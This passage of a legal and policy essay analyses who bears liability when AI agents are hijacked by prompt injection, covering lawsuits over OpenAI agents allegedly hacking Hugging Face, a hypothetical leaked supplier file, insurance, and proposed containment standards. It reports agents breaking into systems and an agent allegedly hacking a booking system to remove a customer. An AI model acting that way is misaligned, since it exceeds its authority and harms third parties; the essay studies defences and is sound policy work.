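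LASST alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission, in breach of California's computer crime law. It argues that OpenAI's staff had either actual knowledge or "willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants an injunction and no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It must first show that it was itself injured, and for this it relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

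California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its practices are a public nuisance and that its safety promises were deceptive. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he wants a court to make OpenAI change those practices and give up the profits from them. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) adds that he is seeking civil penalties. According to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. *The T.J. Hooper* shows the limits of that reply in a negligence case, and a company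 can also foresee a problem that it shares with its competitors.

The cases could establish how far section 1714.46 reaches and whether weak containment can be an unlawful business practice. The most important issue for deployers may be what LASST means by "knowingly". If a company "knowingly" causes a break-in because it knew its agents might break into other people's computers, a claimant could try the same argument against a deployer whose browser agent attacks a website after reading a hostile page. A court could distinguish the deployer's case because an outsider gave the instruction, or because OpenAI had far more specific knowledge, from its agents' behaviour in May and June, than a deployer gets from general warnings.

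Neither suit can decide how a court should treat that outsider's crime. Nor can either decide how to divide a loss between a developer and a separate deployer, because OpenAI was both. Neither is a negligence claim for compensation, so the courts will not have to decide whether B was less than P × L. Both could also settle without a ruling on the law. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open question. Congress may answer part of it first. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by senators for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models.

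### One leaked file

Suppose the false supplier's email works, and the firm's assistant sends out a file containing a real supplier's prices and the bank details of four self-employed drivers. The real supplier loses $400,000 in profit when a rival undercuts it. The firm rents the assistant from a software vendor for $60,000 a year. The vendor rents its model from a developer and uses a file-search tool made by another company.

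The supplier's best claim is probably against the firm, for breach of contract. If the firm promised without qualification to keep the prices secret, it is liable however careful it was, even though prompt injection has no general fix. If it promised only reasonable care, the court has to consider whether the assistant should have been able to send files outside the firm. Without a contract, the supplier would have to bring a negligence claim for a purely financial loss, which courts usually reject.

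The drivers have no such contract with the firm. In the EU or Britain they could claim compensation under data protection law for financial loss and distress. They could also sue the vendor, but as a processor it is liable only if it broke the duties the law places on processors or departed from the controller's instructions. In Pennsylvania they would cite *Dittman*, and the firm would answer that they were never its employees.

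The firm would then try to recover its losses from its vendor. Business software contracts commonly exclude lost profits and cap the vendor's liability at the previous year's fees. Even if the exclusion does not apply, the firm recovers at most $60,000 and must bear the other $340,000 of the supplier's loss, plus whatever it owes the drivers. The vendor may also argue that its manual warned about prompt injection and that the firm itself turned on outside mail. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms, but are reluctant to do so when the businesses have similar bargaining power. The cap does not bind the supplier or the drivers, who never agreed to it.

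The vendor probably has a similar cap in its contract with the model developer. The search tool's maker might be liable if the tool opened files that the employee had no right to see, but is not at fault if the tool found the file it was asked for. The employee only requested a summary and is unlikely to be liable.

Users who run their own agents are more exposed. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an agent can do more damage the more permissions a user grants it, and a person who gives an agent access to a credit card and an email account makes much the same choice as a deployer.

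In the office case most of the loss stays with the firm, so it has a strong reason to restrict the mail tool, which it can do more cheaply than anyone else. But the developer, the only one that can retrain the model, pays little or nothing. Anat Lior, a Drexel University law professor quoted by Axios, thinks the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for deployers whose choices contribute to the harm. Standard contracts do nearly the opposite. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap for data breaches, along with prompt notice of security reports and of changes to the model or its defaults, but a small one generally has to accept the vendor's terms.

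### Insurance

The firm's insurer may not pay the $340,000. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, and some now exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

Cyber insurance fits the loss better, but its wording can still leave cover in dispute. Many policies cover "unauthorised access" to the customer's systems. An insurer could argue that access was authorised because an authorised assistant opened the file for an authorised employee. The firm would reply that the attacker had no authority to direct the search. Some insurers avoid this dispute. In 2024 Coalition, a specialist cyber insurer, began offering wording that expressly includes security failures involving AI. Cover for payments made as a result of deception often has a much lower limit,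 which matters if a hijacked assistant gives an employee false bank details.

Insurers also find the risk hard to price, both because they have few past claims to study and because one attack could hit many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms that use the same assistant, each with a 0.1% chance a year of a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $5,000 per firm, so premiums slightly above that would cover an average year. But if one email works against every firm, the insurer has a 0.1% chance a year of owing $5 billion, after collecting little more than $5 million in premiums. It can respond by charging more, capping its total payout or excluding the risk.

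An insurer can also ask what the assistant is able to do. A firm whose mail tool refuses outside addresses is less likely to suffer the shared loss, and could reasonably expect a lower premium than one that bought a filter. The firm's answers have to be accurate. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because its customer, International Control Services, had not used multi-factor authentication in the way its application described. The customer agreed to give up the policy. A firm that tells its insurer that an employee approves every outgoing message could lose its coverage in the same way if a software update turns the approvals off.

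## Whether containment should be the minimum standard

An insurer can charge a firm more for an assistant that can send messages to any address, but the firm may pay the higher premium and leave the assistant unrestricted. A stricter approach would treat the lack of a limit on recipients as careless in itself. Under this proposal, a deployer breaches its duty of care if its system reads untrusted material, can cause serious harm, and relies only on filters or model training to stop that material from triggering the harm.

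Untrusted material includes anything an outsider can write, even if the deployer stores it. Whether the system can cause serious harm depends on what it could do with its tools if it were hijacked, however unlikely that is. A claimant would still have to prove duty, causation and damage.

An employee who approves each action is neither a filter nor a trained model, so a firm could meet the standard's literal wording by adding an approval button that staff click routinely. A sensible version would count approval only if ordinary software enforces it and the employee checks the action against something the attacker cannot alter, such as the firm's own record of suppliers' bank details.

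### Supporters and doubters

Most of the support for containment as a minimum standard is engineering advice that makes no claim about the law. David C recommends fixed safeguards outside the model, and Cheng and Tsao call their split between a reader and an actor "a baseline security requirement" for agents that handle untrusted input. *MATRA* (2026), an analysis of attacks on the agent platform OpenClaw, also finds that the most effective controls restrict what the agent can reach. In one scenario, giving the agent read-only access to a database cut the risk score from 6 to 3 because a hijacked agent could no longer change the data.

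*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that telling a model "do not delete files" is not a security control, and that a system meant only to read should have a read-only connection. Existing law does not clearly require this of deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act does not require deployers to anticipate that someone may hijack an agent for another purpose.

*Acting with AI* comes closest to proposing a legal rule. Under its "Reasonable Agent Standard", a developer would meet its duty of care by building specific features into an agent's interface and architecture, which an auditor could check for. But the standard applies to developers, and its main purpose is to keep people involved in an agent's plans.

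Meta presents its Rule of Two as a measure to use "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". A legislature could copy that condition, though someone would have to decide when researchers had met it.

The doubters mostly object to a rigid rule, not to containment itself. The Frontier Model Forum says agents differ substantially in architecture, so the appropriate controls differ too. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law suits AI models because it is general and flexible enough to cover their many uses, and a fixed rule would give up some of that flexibility.

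OpenAI advises developers to design systems so that a successful manipulation does limited damage. But it also sells a browser agent that it says takes actions in the browser "just as you would", and it relies heavily on automated attacks and retraining to protect that agent. A strict containment standard could force OpenAI to narrow the product considerably.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The economic argument for putting the burden on deployers comes from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book on tort theory in fifty years. Calabresi wanted to minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them, so he suggested placing losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can reduce that total most cheaply.

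Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned this into a test for courts. The judge decides only which party was best placed to compare a precaution's costs with its benefits and act on that comparison, and makes that party bear the loss. Learned Hand's formula requires the judge to make the comparison.

For the office assistant, that party is usually the firm, which knows how its staff work and controls the assistant's settings. The supplier whose prices leak cannot change those settings. The model's developer can make hijackings rarer, but it does not know how often the firm's staff write to clients. If it switched off outside mail for everyone, some firms would lose more from the lost time than from the leaks.

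Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, shows why a court might consider the liability of companies further up the supply chain. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a maker of turbines could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos in parts that others added later. The turbine maker was often in a better position to give the warning. Similarly, a vendor that ships an assistant with external email enabled by default could prevent thousands of careless installations by changing that setting.

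*Governing AI Agents* (2025) would also consider who can pay for the harm afterwards. A small deployer may control the right setting but be unable to pay for a $5 million loss. The practitioner's newsletter secureagentics notes that Britain's Information Commissioner has suggested suppliers may eventually need to put strong controls in place before deployment, because leaving governance to end users will not always work.

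Courts can hold more than one party responsible. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes Colorado's 2026 law, which divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in certain discrimination cases. Still, when one company supplies a model and another gives it access to the payroll, the second can take precautions more easily.

Calabresi's argument does not by itself justify mandatory containment. If the deployer knows best whether a limit is worth having, the law could make the deployer pay for the harm and let it choose its own precautions. The best further reason to require containment is that an outsider can check it before anything goes wrong.

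### Design standards and performance standards

A design standard prescribes a method, while a performance standard prescribes a result and lets each company decide how to reach it. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2002), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, give the example of a rule that plants beside a railway must not become a fire hazard or block the view. That is a loose performance standard, and a tight one would require the plants to stay at least three feet from the track. A design standard might tell the railway which weedkiller to spray and when.

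Regulators often prefer performance standards because companies can look for the cheapest method and adopt better ones as they appear. But somebody has to measure the result, which is fairly easy for chimney smoke because a meter can run all day. For rare disasters such as a nuclear accident, Coglianese and colleagues note, the regulator has to predict performance instead. The journal version of *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) cites Stephen Breyer's observation that performance standards are often hard to enforce because good tests are hard to devise.

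Prompt injection is harder still, because an attacker can study the defence and change the attack. Suppose a regulator requires that no more than one hostile email in 1,000 succeed. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 independent attacks with no successes, and the result would cover only attacks of that kind. If the regulator publishes the attacks, developers can train their models on them without making the models much safer against other attacks. If it keeps them secret, a firm cannot tell in advance whether it complies. The measured success rate also depends on the attacker, as the coding tests with two versions of Shade showed.

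A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by assuming that the hijacking has already succeeded. An inspector could replace the model with a short program that outputs the worst commands available, such as sending the payroll file to a stranger or deleting the client folder, and check whether the surrounding software blocks each one. The inspector doesn't need to be good at fooling models, and the result will still hold if attackers later write more convincing emails.

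A rule of this kind is still a performance standard. It requires that a hijacked assistant be unable to send confidential files outside the firm, but lets the firm choose whether to achieve this with an address list, a separate reader or no mail tool at all. A rule requiring every firm to install CaMeL would be a design standard.

The inspector could still miss a leak through a route that nobody thought to test. *MATRA* found that a sandbox that blocked leaks through system commands did not stop those through messages or formatted text. A certificate should therefore list the routes the inspector tried, because one that said only "contained" could give false comfort, as certificates for insecure industrial controllers did.

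Clear rules would especially help small firms. A dental practice with six staff cannot hire people to spend a month attacking its AI assistant, but it can switch off the assistant's access to outside email. Coglianese and colleagues observe that some firms would rather be told exactly what to do than pay to work it out. The Mercatus Center, which favours performance standards, concedes that a firm following a design standard can be confident it complies.

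The dental practice would have less certainty if it had to decide for itself what counts as "serious harm", though an official code with worked examples could help. Its software also might not offer the right setting, which is a reason to put some of the duty on vendors.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that contained agents would do less useful work for firms, as happened in the tests of CaMeL and FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues consider such tests unfair to containment. The proposal also does not require such elaborate designs, since limiting the one dangerous power may be enough.

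OpenAI compares AI systems to human customer-service staff. A company expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the refunds staff can give, which seldom stops them from doing their jobs. Phones are another encouraging precedent. Willison thinks the fight against viruses has gone much better on mobile platforms, which tightly restrict what software can do, than it did when computer users had to protect themselves.

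Neither comparison helps much with an agent whose job is to visit unfamiliar websites and act on what it finds there. A strict rule would effectively ban some of these agents. A ban may be right if the worst outcome is grave enough, but supporters of the rule should admit that they are asking for one.

Containment also does not prevent some harms, such as a false summary that leads an employee to pay a fraudster, and a firm might install the required limits and neglect everything else. Containment should therefore be a minimum and never a complete defence. A court could find that a firm had properly restricted its mail tool but was careless in letting staff change bank details without confirming them by phone.

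Few independent researchers have tested these designs with attacks made to defeat them. Confidence in fixed limits, such as the reader's lack of a mail tool, does not depend on such tests, but confidence in any part that still relies on a model's judgement does. A legal rule should therefore give a deployer much more credit for fixed limits than for parts that rely on a model's judgement.

The Frontier Model Forum's point about different architectures matters more if lawmakers write today's favourite design into a statute. If a 2004 law had required non-executable memory, software companies could have complied and done nothing more while attackers moved on to return-oriented programming. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by specifying what a hijacked system must be unable to do.

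They could also add what Coglianese and colleagues call an equivalency clause, which lets a company depart from a prescribed method if it shows that another works about as well. But companies must have more than one feasible method to choose from. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* quotes the US government's budget office as saying it is "misleading" to call something a performance standard if there is only one feasible way to meet it.

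The hardest objection to making containment the minimum standard is that models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. In Cheng and Tsao's comparison, attacks from a public email competition succeeded about 30–60% of the time against older, undefended models, but 2.83% of the time against GPT-5 mini, also undefended. The older GPT-4o mini needed five extra defences to reach about 2%. OpenAI likewise says that most of the data-theft attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail because training makes the model refuse.

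The 2.83% partly reflects the age of the attacks, which people had written to beat older models. OpenAI also supplemented training with a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from a conversation that is about to go to an outsider, and either blocks it or asks the user. Many office assistants will run on cheaper models, and OpenAI concedes that relying on a "maximally intelligent" model is not always feasible or cost-effective.

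Hardening may well be enough where the worst outcome is minor, and the proposal already exempts those systems. The difficult cases are those where the possible harm is serious, but a resistant model has made it rare and containment would be expensive. An absolute rule would sometimes be wrong in these cases.

### Four possible rules

*Mandatory containment* would require fixed limits on every system that reads untrusted text, without exceptions.

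A *power threshold* would require containment only for systems whose powers exceed a set level, for example those that can send confidential data outside the organisation, move more than $1,000 or destroy records that have no backup.

Under a *rebuttable presumption*, a court would assume that a deployer was careless if it gave a system serious powers without containment. The deployer could rebut this with records from before the attack that show which limits it considered and why it had good reason to choose something else.

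Under *strict liability*, the deployer could protect its system however it liked, but would pay for all the harm a hijacking caused.

Three deployments show where these rules differ. The first is a bot on a shop's website that answers questions in plain text, using product pages and customer reviews. It has no tools and no access to private data. The second is the office assistant in its original form, which can read email, search files and write to anyone. The third is an agent that reads invoices sent by email and pays them.

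| Rule | Question-answering bot | Office assistant | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory containment | Complies already | Needs fixed limits, even where they cost more than they save | Needs fixed limits on payees and amounts |
| Power threshold | Exempt | Depends on which powers count | Needs the same limits |
| Rebuttable presumption | No presumption | Careless unless the firm's records justify another precaution | Careless, with little chance of rebuttal |
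| Strict liability | Shop pays for harmful false answers | Firm pays for every leak and chooses its own precautions | Firm pays for every diverted payment and will usually adopt limits |

The shop already meets three of the four rules, all but strict liability, because the bot's lack of tools is a fixed limit. But a hidden instruction in a review might still make the bot tell a customer that a recalled heater is safe. Under those three rules, an injured customer would have to prove that the shop was negligent in the ordinary sense, perhaps by questioning its decision to let reviews influence answers about safety. Under strict liability, the shop would pay even if it had not been negligent. It might then remove reviews from the bot's input, which would cost little, or give up a useful bot.

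Support for containment as a minimum standard is strongest in the case of the payment agent. Its deployer can restrict payments to accounts already in the firm's records, require a matching purchase order and cap the daily total. If the cap is $2,000 and staff check the payments every five working days, a hijacked agent can misdirect at most $10,000 between checks. A deployer that had only a filter would struggle to justify omitting these limits. Under strict liability, a firm able to pay for the losses it causes would probably adopt them even if no rule required it to.

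The rules lead to different results for the office assistant in the earlier example, where a ban on outside mail cut the expected yearly loss from $100,000 to $10,000. The ban cost one firm $80,000 a year and another $110,000, because the second firm's staff write to clients all day. Under mandatory containment, the second firm would have to spend $110,000 to prevent $90,000 of expected loss, unless it found a cheaper limit. Under the presumption, it could use those figures to defend going without the ban, provided it had taken other sensible precautions. The first firm could not, because the ban would cost it less than the loss it prevented.

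Strict liability would lead both firms to the same choices without a judge having to check their calculations. The ban would cost the first firm $80,000 a year and leave $10,000 in expected losses, for a total of $90,000, which is less than the $100,000 it would expect to lose without the ban. The second firm would face $120,000 a year with the ban and $100,000 without it, so it would not adopt the ban and would compensate the supplier if prices leaked.

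That calculation assumes the firm can pay. A firm with only $200,000 in assets cannot lose more than that, so a 2% annual chance of a $5 million judgment costs it about $4,000 a year on average. It has no financial reason to spend $80,000 on a limit. Compulsory insurance would help, but only if insurers were willing to sell it. IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, also reports concerns that strict liability could expose companies to losses with no clear boundary and weaken other people's reasons to take care. For instance, a supplier certain of compensation might be less careful about who receives its price list.

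The power threshold avoids these problems only if lawmakers choose the right powers. A threshold based only on money would not cover the office assistant, which can leak every price list without transferring any money. A limit on single payments would do little to stop an attacker who can make a hundred small ones. Firms would also have a reason to design systems that fall just below the threshold.

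The presumption is the best fit for the office assistant. Unlike Ramakrishnan's malfunction proposal, it would apply only when a limit is missing. Its weakness is that consultants would soon sell ready-made justifications, which a judge might accept too readily. The American grid regulator faced a similar risk with exceptions for old equipment, and it required clear criteria and a report of each exception. Courts could also refuse to accept a supplier's low attack rate as sufficient when no independent tester had tried to beat the defence.

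For payment agents, a fixed requirement is probably better. The limits are cheap and familiar, an inspector can test them in an afternoon, and a presumption would mostly add legal fees in cases the deployer ought to lose. Lawmakers know much less about what limits cost in ordinary office work. Sharkey argues more generally that lawsuits can produce the information regulators need to write good safety rules for a new technology. Deployers' records of the limits they rejected, and what those limits would have cost, would be a useful part of that information.
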